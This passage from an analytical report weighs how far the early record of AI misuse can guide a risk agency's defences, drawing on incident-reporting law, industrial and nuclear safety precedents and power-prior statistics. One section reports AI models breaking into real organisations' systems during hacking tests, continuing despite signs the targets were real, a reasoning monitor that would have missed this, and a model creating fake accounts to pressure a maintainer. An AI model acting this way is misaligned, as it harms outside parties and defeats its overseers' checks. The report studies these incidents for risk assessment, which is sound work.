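One of the EU AI Act's reporting duties covers high-risk systems, including software that scores credit, sorts job applications and marks exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. These reports could reveal slow harms that newspapers miss, such as the credit-scoring case that Mengesha and colleagues imagined. But the EU has postponed the main deadline for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. The agency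 will probably not receive many such reports before 2028.

The Act's separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models already applies, but it is unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. By contrast, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case in which the company may have reported more than the law required.

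In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the law might not cover similar ones in future.

In October 2026 the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), although lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had caused problems (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). If the reporting system had been working well, the Commission would already have had a reliable count.

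California's law was in force by May 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both are narrow, so they should mainly produce information about rare disasters and losses of control that companies might otherwise have kept private. They will add almost nothing about voice-clone fraud or sexual deepfakes, because single cases are far too small to qualify. The company whose model a fraudster used may also never find out what happened to the victim.

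The agency would have to arrange access to the reports, since the authorities are not required to publish them. The number of reports should jump when a new reporting duty begins, because a larger share of incidents will be recorded, so the agency might need two or three years of data before it could infer much about harm from an increase.

Even a strict law leaves gaps. Paeth and colleagues note that a company may have lost the logs that would explain an incident, or never kept them. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few reporting systems both punish those responsible and help others learn. People are less willing to admit a mistake to an authority that might fine them. American aviation deals with this partly by having several reporting channels. Its regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups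 such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A similar programme for AI misuse might let bank employees report a suspicious call without exposing their bank to a penalty for having been fooled.

### What a perfect record would leave out

If all of this worked, the agency would have an accurate list of every harm that AI misuse caused in 2026. That would correct the present records, which misstate current harm, but the list might still be a poor guide to harm in 2031 or 2041.

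American records of computer crime in 2005 were incomplete, and they were also a poor guide to later crime. Even if every firm and victim had reported every loss, viruses and auction fraud would probably still have dominated the list, with a few cases of ransomware far below them. An analyst using complete data to predict the threats of 2020 would have underestimated ransomware about as much as one using the actual records, and might have been more confident in the prediction.

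Which fault matters more depends on the decision. For the training course that will be ready in a year, the main danger is that the agency has misjudged today's scams, so better reporting is well worth paying for. If only about one victim in twenty complains, correcting for those who don't could multiply the agency's estimate of the number of frauds by twenty. But that correction wouldn't help the agency predict whether someone will be able to shut down the payment system in five years.

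Better reporting can help a little in judging longer-term threats if it includes failed attempts, which can show where criminals are stuck, as GPCode did. A bank that stops an intruder halfway into its payment system knows which step the intruder could not complete. The agency could ask banks for that information without waiting for an attack serious enough to fall under the new laws.

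## Do frequent small harms warn of rare large ones?

Most recorded misuse of AI does far less damage than a break-in at a bank's payment system could. The case against anchoring assumes that such frequent small harms do not predict rare large ones. Safety researchers have debated this assumption for almost a century, mostly in connection with factories, mines and refineries.

### Heinrich's triangle

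In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, published a study of industrial accidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. The numbers form a triangle when stacked in layers with the major injury on top.

Many companies came to believe that this ratio was steady, and that they could therefore judge the risk of a death by counting minor accidents. They also believed that minor and serious accidents had the same causes, so preventing one kind would prevent the other. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, point out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's data on some 50,000 incidents are no longer available. Later studies disagree about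 whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes.

Safety staff at General Motors began to doubt the triangle in the late 1980s, when they noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the sprains and strains in the company's injury reports. One of them recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that senior managers' faith in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to getting this across.

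Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next, using data on more than 27,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) added a breakdown of the causes.

| Type of accident | Change in the odds of a death next year, per extra accident | The same, adjusted for hours worked and other accidents | Most common cause |
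|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 | Handling materials (46%) |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (may be chance) | Handling materials (34%) |
| Lesser injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (may be chance) | Handling materials (35%) |
| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 | Roof falls (73%) |

After adjustment for hours worked, only disabling injuries and near misses still predict deaths in mines. Without the adjustment, every type of accident seems to predict deaths, but much of that pattern arises because mines where people work more hours have more accidents of all kinds.

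Moore and colleagues suggest that ordinary injuries may have less in common with deaths than near misses do. Handling materials caused about a third of ordinary injuries, but it is not among the ten most common causes of death, while roof falls are. American mines have to report only certain dangerous kinds of near misses, such as roof falls, fires, explosions and floods. These near misses may predict deaths because regulators chose them for resembling fatal accidents.

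This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The adjusted figures for near misses and ordinary injuries are very close, and handling materials is also the main cause of disabling injuries. The study treats a year with 29 deaths, like the year the Upper Big Branch mine exploded, the same as a year with one death, so it is better evidence about single deaths than about disasters.

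### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed into a drum with a tall stack open to the air, and liquid shot out of the top. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

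Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there in 2004, and BP's executives considered intervening but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. Preventing an explosion depends on other things, such as working alarms and sound pipes, so a refinery's injury rate can fall while its pipes corrode. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistakenly taken falling injury rates at all five of its American refineries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that a similar focus on personal safety contributed to the Macondo oil well blowout of 2010.

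Other small events at Texas City did give warning. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery. The same drum was also involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near the ground and could have exploded if ignited. One of the eight began when another tower overfilled and its level gauge gave operators a misleading reading. The refinery's owners investigated only two or three of the eight.

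Warning signs are easy to pick out after an explosion, and other refineries may have had similar leaks without a disaster. But some people at Texas City recognised the danger beforehand. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

### Precursors at nuclear power plants

Hindsight is less of a problem if analysts assess events as they happen, without knowing whether a disaster will follow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979. Its analysts estimate the chance that an event at a nuclear plant would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. If the chance is at least one in a million, they class the event as a precursor.

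One of the most serious recent precursors happened at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) describes how a storm with winds over 100 miles per hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling, so two emergency diesel generators supplied power for about 25 hours. During that time, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators had to bypass the strainer.

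The core was not close to melting, but Hunter estimated the chance of core damage had been 8 in 10,000. According to the NRC, the event was the first precursor since 2012 with a chance of at least 1 in 10,000.

Analysts get such a number by working out what else would have had to fail. In the most likely route to core damage at Duane Arnold, both generators would have failed, then both of the systems that could pump water into the reactor without them, and operators would have failed to restore power within 30 minutes. To use invented figures, if there were a 1 in 100 chance of both generators failing, a 1 in 20 chance of both pumping systems then failing, and a 1 in 2 chance of operators being too late, this route would have a chance of 1 in 4,000. The analysts then add up the chances of all the routes they can identify.

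Failures can also share a cause. The debris that blocked one generator's strainer could have blocked the other's too, so Hunter could not treat the two as independent. The result also depends on assumptions about the plant's portable emergency generators and pumps, which had a short track record. Without them, the estimated chance of core damage would have been about ten times higher. Hunter assumed that this portable equipment was three times as likely to fail as permanently installed equipment, although early data suggested that the true figure could be higher.

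Even a rough estimate of this kind is more useful than a count, because it gives more weight to events that came closer to disaster. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, but analysts screened out 141 and examined only the other 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

The same reasoning explains why Texas City's leaks were a better warning than its injuries. A small event is a useful warning of a disaster when it involves some of the steps that would lead to one. The agency can list the steps that would lead to a long payment outage and check how far each incident got. A cloned-voice call to a grandmother involves almost none of them. A thief who steals a bank employee's password may have taken an early step. An intruder who gets into the payment system and tampers with its backups has completed most of the steps, so one such intruder should worry the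 agency more than 10,000 cloned-voice calls.

### What an empty record can show

If the agency finds no incidents far along the path, it has to decide how reassured to be by the fact that a long payment outage has never happened.

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record, we can set this chance to 5%:

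(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*.

If a country's payment system has run for 30 years without a long outage caused by an attack, the upper bound on the annual risk is 3/30, or 10%. At that rate, there would be a 41% chance of at least one such outage during the five years it takes to build a back-up payment channel. The true risk may be far lower, but 30 years without such an outage isn't enough evidence alone to show that.

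The agency could get a tighter bound by combining the records of 40 similar countries over 25 years. That would give 1,000 country-years and an upper bound of 0.3% a year. But this assumes the countries' risks are independent, and if their banks use the same software, one attack might hit several countries at once.

The assumption that *p* stays the same is harder to defend. If AI agents capable of a long break-in have existed for only two of the 30 years, only those two years bear directly on the risk from them. The shortcut does not work for so few trials. The exact formula gives an upper bound of about 78% a year, so two years without an event are compatible with almost any level of risk.

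New actors can also make an old record misleading. US airlines made well over 100 million flights before September 2001 without a hijacker flying one into a building. The rule of three would have put the risk at no more than 3 in 100 million per flight, but hijackers with a new aim then seized four aircraft in one morning. A new complementary technology can have the same effect, as Bitcoin did for ransomware.

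The older years still provide some evidence about attacks that do not depend on the new capability, and about hostile states that could perhaps have caused an outage but chose not to. The risk can also rise without any new technology or attacker. The Baker Panel warned that a long time without an accident can make people complacent, so they neglect the controls that had kept them safe.

### Why past averages can mislead

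Even a record that includes some serious losses may give the wrong average. When losses have a heavy tail, very large ones are rare but make up much of the total, so most short records will miss them.

Suppose attacks on a payment system cost $10 million every year, and each year there is also a 1 in 100 chance of an outage costing $10 billion. The true average is $110 million a year. But there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without such an outage, and an agency using those years would estimate an average of $10 million, one eleventh of the true figure.

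By August 2004, BP's Texas City refinery had lost $136 million that year to fires, leaks and similar accidents, already more than 90% of such losses at all BP's refineries. The explosion there in 2005 cost more than $1.5 billion.

The nuclear record is similarly uneven. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 had a chance of core damage above one in a million. Three had a chance above 1 in 10, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. If we add up the chances for all 63,005, those three account for at least about a third of the total. A random sample of 1,000 events would probably include none of the three.

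### Scams, biological attacks and AI agents

Scams make up much of the recorded misuse of AI, but they have little in common with a biological attack beyond the possible need to get around a model's safeguards. A scammer needs a way to collect money, while a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which AI did not clearly provide in the 2025 trial with novices. Biosecurity officials would learn almost nothing if scams doubled next year, but much more if one person got dangerous advice from a model and then tried to order the DNA needed to act on it.

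Some AI accidents are closer to a disaster than most misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company later found a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

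Nobody was trying to harm these organisations, so the incidents were not misuse. But they included some of the steps that could lead to a serious loss of control, in which an AI system does great harm and its operators cannot stop it. The table compares possible steps towards such a loss of control with what Anthropic found in its four incidents.

| Possible step towards a serious loss of control | Anthropic's four incidents |
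|---|---|
| Reaching real outside systems | Yes, through a configuration mistake |
| Continuing despite signs that the harm is real | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Hiding its actions from the people in charge | Not found |
| Coordinating with other AI agents | Not found |
| Pursuing goals beyond the assigned task | Not found |

In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still usually went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed this case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. For a threat model, this weakness may matter more than the damage done,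 because people might rely on the monitor in a worse incident.

The reassuring half of the table covers only these four incidents, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in one of its tests, in which the model created fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. The model's behavior in that test is closer to deceiving its operators than anything Anthropic found in the other four incidents, though it is not the same.

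It is hard to say how common such behaviour is, because the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found only the four incidents at this level of severity, or about 1 in 120 million. But very few of those transcripts can have involved a model with instructions to hack something, no cybersecurity safeguards and an accidental internet connection. In a simulated test that recreated such conditions, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

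Developers can rerun an incident to see how close it came to being worse, which nuclear analysts cannot do with a storm. In one incident, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the test and found that it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Nobody can yet calculate a figure for AI like the 1 in 1,250 for Duane Arnold. Nuclear analysts have years of data on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI models hide their actions or coordinate with one another. The next model may also behave differently.

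The incidents also share some steps with a deliberate attack on the payment system. In runs of about 10 to 34 hours, the models found ways into real systems and, in the most serious case, used stolen login details, without a person directing each step. An attacker would also have to deal with old banking software and stop engineers from restoring backups, which the models did not have to do. The agency can learn about those two steps before any attack by hiring testers to try them on a copy of the payment system.

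## How to set the weight

Hired testers who tried to break into a copy of the payment system would give the agency evidence that no incident record contains. The agency would then have to combine the test results with the incident record, and phrases like "a lot of weight" are too vague for that. Medical statisticians, who often have to decide how far to trust an old trial, have a method that expresses the weight as a number. The agency would still have to choose the number, but the method would show when the choice affects the decision.

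### The power prior

Suppose researchers are testing a drug and have results from an earlier trial. Treating the old patients as part of the new trial could mislead if the two groups differ, but ignoring them wastes information. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) proposed a compromise called the power prior.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood measures how well each possible value fits the data, and multiplying the two gives the updated belief. Ibrahim and Chen raise the likelihood of the old data to a power, *a*, between 0 and 1, so that the old data count in full at 1 and not at all at 0. According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, this is like adding *a* × *n* patients from an old trial of *n*, so at a weight of 0.3, 100 old patients count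 as 30.

The weight given to older data can change a trial's conclusion. One of Ibrahim and Chen's examples is a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 183 patients with inherited clotting disorders. An older trial had tested AZT on 823 patients selected on a different basis. The plausible range for the drug's effect included zero when the older trial had an average weight of 0.02, but just excluded zero when the average weight was 0.53.

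For the agency, the record of AI misuse corresponds to the old trial, and the years when its defence will be working to the new one. It has no data from those years yet, so it has to base its estimate on the prior and the discounted record.

Suppose frauds occur independently, at a steady rate of λ a year. The likelihood of *y* frauds in *T* years is proportional to λ^*y* × e^(−λ*T*). Raising this to the power *a* gives the likelihood of *a* × *y* frauds in *a* × *T* years. A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, which is proportional to λ^(*A* − 1) × e^(−*B*λ) and works like an imaginary record of *A* events in *B* years. Multiplying the two adds the real record, after discounting, to the imaginary one. The average of the result is:

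estimated events per year = (*A* + *a* × *y*) / (*B* + *a* × *T*)

*On the normalized power prior* (De Carvalho and Ibrahim, 2020) gives the general form of this result for a large family of standard models. For the agency, *A*/*B* is the yearly rate it would expect without the record, based on capability tests, engineers' knowledge and history. *B* measures, in years of observation, how much the agency trusts that expectation.

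### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The agency's other evidence suggests 50 AI-assisted frauds a year, and it gives this estimate the same weight as one year of observation (*A* = 50, *B* = 1). The record contains 200 frauds in two years, with an average loss of $0.5 million. For an attack on infrastructure, the other evidence suggests one every five years (*A* = 1, *B* = 5). The record contains none in two years, and the agency assumes an attack would cost $250 million.

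If the record counts in full, the estimate for frauds is (50 + 200) / (1 + 2), or about 83 a year. The estimate for attacks is (1 + 0) / (5 + 2), or one every seven years. Multiplying each rate by the loss per event gives the last row of the table.

| Weight on the record (*a*) | Expected yearly loss from fraud | Expected yearly loss from attacks | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25.0 million | $50.0 million | Attack |
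| 0.5 | $37.5 million | $41.7 million | Attack |
| About 0.68 | $39.4 million | $39.4 million | Neither |
| 1 | $41.7 million | $35.7 million | Fraud |

Giving the record more weight raises the fraud estimate, because it contains twice as many frauds as expected under the prior, and lowers the attack estimate, because it contains no attacks. Setting the two expected losses equal gives 8*a*² + 2*a* − 5 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.68. An agency that chose 0.65 when the right weight was 0.70 would rank the threats wrongly, but the mistake would do little harm because the two expected losses are nearly equal at that weight.

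The assumed cost of an attack has a larger effect. The weight can change the ranking only if that cost is between $125 million and about $292 million. Below that range fraud always ranks first, and above it attacks always do. If the cost doubles to $500 million, for example, the expected loss from attacks is at least $71 million a year at any weight.

Experts could easily disagree by more than that. In 2012, faulty trading software cost one firm, Knight Capital, $440 million in 45 minutes (Srivastava and Sah, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, 2026). The agency should therefore check whether any plausible weight would change its decision before arguing about the weight. Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues recommend trying several weights, including 0 and 1 (*The Power Prior*, 2015). If both give the same ranking, the agency can stop debating the weight.

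The agency can also give each set of old data its own weight, as Ibrahim and colleagues allow. This makes sense here because some kinds of misuse change faster than others. If the fraud record gets full weight, attacks rank first whenever the weight on the attack record is below 0.5.

### What discounting cannot fix

When the agency discounts the record, it relies more on the prior, which may be less accurate. Suppose that by the time the defence is ready, frauds are running at 150 a year. The record (100 a year) is out of date and too low, but the prior (50 a year) is even lower. With the record at full weight, the agency would have estimated 83 frauds a year, which is closer to 150 than the 50 it would have estimated by ignoring the record.

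Discounting doesn't correct reporting bias either. If only one fraud in twenty enters the record, the 200 recorded frauds represent about 4,000. Halving the weight on the record lowers the estimate from 83 frauds a year to 75, which is further from the true number. Correcting the count and then halving the weight gives 1,025 a year. The agency should therefore correct the count as well as it can before choosing a weight. It would also need to correct the average loss, since people may be more likely to report large frauds than small ones. If it has no good estimate of how many frauds go unreported, it can at least treat recorded incidents as a lower limit on the real number, as Mengesha and colleagues do.

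The record of no attacks has a different weakness, which is that it covers only two years. By the logic of the rule of three, so short a record is compatible with a high risk. The formula allows for this, because even at full weight the two years without an attack lower the estimate only from one attack every five years to one every seven. The estimate for attacks therefore depends mostly on the prior, which the agency needs to be able to defend.

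### Evidence for the prior

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about a possible misuse into plausibility, performance and observed use.

Experts test plausibility by trying to make an AI system do the harmful task at least once. Researchers test performance by measuring how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task, and whether it does better than existing tools. Observed use is the record of real misuse.

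Goldstein and Sastry show why one successful demonstration is not enough to establish a threat. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made this comparison found a less clear threat. A performance test can also increase concern. When researchers sent letters to 7,132 U.S. state legislators, the legislators answered those written by AI only slightly less often than those written by people, so someone could use AI to fake public opinion.

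In the agency's formula, plausibility and performance tests help to set *A* and *B*, and observed use supplies *y* and *T*. Goldstein and Sastry's framework has no numerical weights, but two of the limits they give for observed use match steps in the calculation. Many misuses go undetected, which is a reason to correct *y*. Today's use also may not carry over to later systems or to attackers with different intentions. They call this risk "projection", and it is a reason to lower *a*.

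Goldstein and Sastry warn that tests of one model may not apply to more capable successors, so an agency planning for 2041 must allow for its 2026 tests becoming outdated, as well as the record. It can do this by reducing *A* and *B* by the same proportion. With *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 2.5, the prior expected rate is still one attack every five years, but with half the confidence. The same empty record, at full weight, would then lower the expected loss from attacks to $27.8 million instead of $35.7 million.

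Expert forecasts can't easily replace evidence from early misuse. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, in which most of the papers had a success rate below 50%. Goldstein and Sastry conclude that policymakers should not focus on any one kind of evidence.

### Comparing lead time with turnover time

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists several grounds for judging whether old data are relevant. They include whether the patients and treatments are similar, whether researchers measured the results in the same way, how recent the data are, and whether medical care has changed since.

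A record of misuse deserves a high weight only if three conditions are likely to hold when the defence takes effect. The actors must have similar aims and resources to those in the record. Their AI systems must have similar capabilities, at least for the step that the defence is meant to block. And no complement that attackers now lack can have become available. A change in any one of these can be enough to make the record a poor guide. For example, hijackers in 2001 used the same kind of aircraft as earlier hijackers but had a different aim.

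There is a formula for the best weight if the agency can measure how much conditions differ. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives it as

*a* = *d* / (2*ND* + *d*)

where *N* is the number of old observations, *d* is the number of unknown quantities in the model, and *D* measures how far the old conditions are from the new ones. If nothing has changed, *D* is 0 and the best weight is 1. In one of Reznik's examples, an event had a 30% chance in each of 1,000 old observations and has a 50% chance now. The best weight is about 0.006, so the 1,000 observations are worth about six new ones. Using them at full weight makes the prediction error about 21 times as large as using the best weight.

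A larger record therefore needs a smaller weight if conditions have changed by the same amount. This matters for databases with thousands of entries, which can look more reliable than they are. Reznik also finds that a rough estimate of *D* is good enough, because the prediction error changes little near the best weight.

The agency can't put its own numbers directly into this formula, because it can't measure conditions in 2031 and because Reznik assumes a prior that contains little information, while the agency's prior contains a good deal. The analysis also covers only a single fixed difference between old and new conditions. If conditions keep drifting, as they do with misuse, it may make sense to give older incidents less weight than recent ones.

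A cruder approach is to compare a defence's lead time with the turnover time of the misuse. One convention is to halve the weight for every turnover time that fits into the lead time:

*a* = 0.5^(lead time ÷ turnover time)

This is a rule of thumb, not a statistical result, but it gives sensible answers at the extremes. A defence that takes effect tomorrow gets a weight close to 1, and one that takes many turnover times gets a weight close to 0. The next table applies the rule to the worked example, using the earlier turnover estimates of about 10 years for the basic tricks of fraud and 1.5 years for the way skilled attackers use AI.

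| Defence ready in | Weight on fraud record | Weight on attack record | Expected yearly loss from fraud | Expected yearly loss from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.93 | 0.63 | $41.3 million | $39.9 million |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.10 | $39.6 million | $48.1 million |
| 15 years | 0.35 | 0.001 | $35.4 million | $50.0 million |

Every row uses the same evidence, but fraud ranks first for a defence that is ready in one year, and attacks rank first for slower defences. The one-year result reverses if attackers' methods change twice as fast as assumed, while the five-year result holds if either turnover time is halved or doubled. The agency would still have to work out how much of each loss a particular defence could prevent, and at what cost.

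### Fraud warnings, patches and DNA screening

The same comparison can guide the design of particular defences. The lead times in these three cases are rough assumptions.

A bank can probably change the fraud warning on its payment screen within weeks. Because the basic trick behind most scams changes slowly, the agency can give this year's record nearly full weight. The tools change faster, which affects what the warning should contain. Advice to listen for a robotic voice may be useless by next year, but advice to hang up and call the relative back should last much longer because it works against the trick, whatever software the scammer uses.

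**Software patching** involves two decisions with different lead times. An organisation choosing which known flaws to fix this week should rely heavily on the record of past attacks, since attackers who are using a flaw today will probably still be using it in a few days. Building the staff and systems to install every patch quickly might take two or three years. By then, skilled attackers may have changed how they use AI once or twice, so the rule of thumb gives the record a weight of only about 0.25 to 0.4. For that decision, the organisation should pay more attention to tests of how fast AI can find and exploit new flaws, because the record doesn't include flaws that nobody has used yet.

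The third case is **screening of DNA synthesis orders**. One company could start screening within months, but rejected customers could go to another, so the defence may need a law that covers every supplier, which could take several years. Screening is still a good candidate for a long-range defence, because attackers will need physical materials however good AI's advice becomes.

The record can add little to this decision at any weight. Suppose the agency's other evidence suggests one serious attempt per century, and the agency trusts that evidence as much as 100 years of observation (*A* = 1, *B* = 100). Three years without an attempt would lower the estimate from 1% a year to 0.97%. Experts on catastrophic risks often disagree by a factor of ten or more, so the agency would learn more by examining their reasons than by adjusting *a*.

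### When to make a new estimate

The agency should decide in advance what would make it revise these figures. The FDA recommends deciding how to use old data before seeing the new results, partly so that nobody can choose evidence to favour a preferred answer. Otherwise, an official who wants to build the payment channel could keep lowering the weight until attacks ranked first.

The clearest reason to make a new estimate is that a missing complement has become available, as Bitcoin did for ransomware. The agency can list what each kind of attacker still lacks and check the list every few months. Beginners in hacking might lack a cheap product that coordinates AI agents without expert help, and a biological attacker might lack a supplier that sells DNA without checking orders. When something on the list becomes available, the agency should lower the weight on the old record at once, and raise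 its prior estimate if the complement was the main obstacle. Waiting for the first attack would be a poor alternative because the estimate would change only after the damage had happened. In the worked example, one attack next year would raise the expected loss at full weight from $35.7 million a year to $62.5 million.

An incident that comes closer to disaster than any before it is another reason to revisit the weight given to early misuse, even if it does no damage. So is the arrival of attackers with a new aim, or a defence that blocks criminals' usual method.

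A surprising count may mean that conditions have changed. With the record at full weight, the model in the worked example predicts between about 63 and 104 frauds next year. If there were 140, the agency should first check whether a new reporting rule or a burst of publicity had increased the share of frauds that victims report. If not, the old record no longer describes current fraud well. The FDA's guide describes "dynamic" methods that automatically reduce the weight when new data conflict with old. These methods would suit fraud much better than national payment outages, because fraud produces new data every week.

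If tests showed that banks could restore their systems within a day, the assumed cost of an attack might fall below $125 million, in which case fraud would rank first at any weight. If the payment channel will take eight years instead of five, the weight on the attack record falls from 0.10 to about 0.02, and the channel's designers should recheck which parts of the plan depend on how attackers work today.
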